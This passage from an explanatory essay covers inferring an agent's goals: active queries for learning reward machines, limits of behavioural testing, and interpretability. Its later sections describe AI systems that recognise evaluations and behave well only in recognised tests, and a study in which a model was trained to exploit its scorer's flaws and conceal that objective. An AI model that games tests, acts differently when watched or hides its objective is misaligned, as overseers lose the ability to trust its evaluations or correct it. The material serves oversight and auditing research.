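In the patrol task, the correct answer is a set of 36 machines, since there are six ways to rename the nodes and six to rename the rooms. The active method reached that set by depth 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials with 200 sampled machines, and in 83.3% of trials with 100. Random queries left an average of 378 machines. In a task where a robot picked up and delivered goods, the active method with 100 sampled machines succeeded in all 15 trials by depth 12, while random queries had found no useful constraint by depth 20.

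| Patrol task | All histories | Active queries |
|---|---|---|
| Depth reached | 9 | 13 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Storage for them | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

The active method needs longer histories but far fewer of them. Its first step, before it chose any queries, took about 2,350 of the 3,545 seconds. Some of the storage saving might also be possible without clever queries, because even the exhaustive version passed the solver only 5,000 random negative examples for each final cell.

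These tasks used a 16-cell grid, and Shehab and colleagues gave the method the robot's exact action probabilities after any history. A real observer would have to estimate them from repeated runs. If the robot followed a chosen path with probability one half at each step, only about one run in 8,000 would follow it for 13 steps. The observer would probably need a simulator that could replay the history up to the last step. Shehab and colleagues describe their work as a foundation and suggest using the statistical bounds from their 2025 method.

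The stopping rule is also stricter than necessary. The method stops early only when the survivors are renamings of one another, because it has no test for whether different machines lead to the same behaviour. In the block task where success and failure could share a node, no query about behaviour could reduce the survivors to renamings, so the search would continue to the theoretical limit for no benefit.

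Such a test is possible for small machines. The observer would first fit rewards to each machine, then run two machines side by side and compare the robot's action probabilities in every reachable combination of cell and nodes. The patrol has at most 256 such combinations. Most of the computation would go into fitting rewards to hundreds of machines. Shehab and colleagues leave integrating an equivalence test to future work.

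### Testing trained AI systems

Some distinguishing tests are too dangerous to run. Amin and Singh's second stage offers the agent a real chance of ending up in the worst state, which is acceptable if that state is an empty corner of a maze. But nobody should give an AI system control of a power grid to find out whether it would misuse it. The observer can use a simulation or lower the stakes, but must then assume that the system would behave the same way in the real case.

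That assumption may fail if the system can recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked language models to tell test transcripts from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The score is the chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Recognising a test makes it possible for a system to behave differently in one, though it may not do so.

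If an agent can recognise tests, the goal grammar gains another condition that a program can read, as in "1 for the coin if this looks like a test, otherwise 1 for cell 4". An agent with this goal goes for the coin in every test it recognises. If it recognises each test independently with probability 0.9, ten passes in a row are only about 2.9 times as likely under A as under this goal. At a probability of 0.5, they are 1,024 times as likely. If it recognises every test, passing provides no evidence for either goal over the other. Making tests harder to recognise can therefore provide more evidence than running many more of them.

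Looking inside the system can help when its behaviour can't settle the question. To separate A from F, a researcher could look for a part of the network that tracks the coin, change it to indicate another cell, and see where the agent goes. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar with an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They found internal signals that predicted the agent's later moves, and could change its route by altering them. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the agent uses the signals.

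Some evidence suggests that access beyond conversation helps identify a language model's objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to discover the objective without being told it. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only converse with the model failed. Because the training data also helped, the result doesn't show how much the teams could have learned from the weights alone.

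Internal evidence can also mislead. A network may track the coin only to find its way to the end of the level. Different parts of an agent can indicate different goals, as the actor and critic did in CoinRun. An observer who found the correct answer represented inside one of Mishra and colleagues' biased language models could easily have mispredicted the model's choice. Editing a network can put it in a state that never arises in normal use, where its response is weak evidence of its usual goal. The observer should use an internal signal to choose the next behavioural test, and keep both programs until a test separates them.
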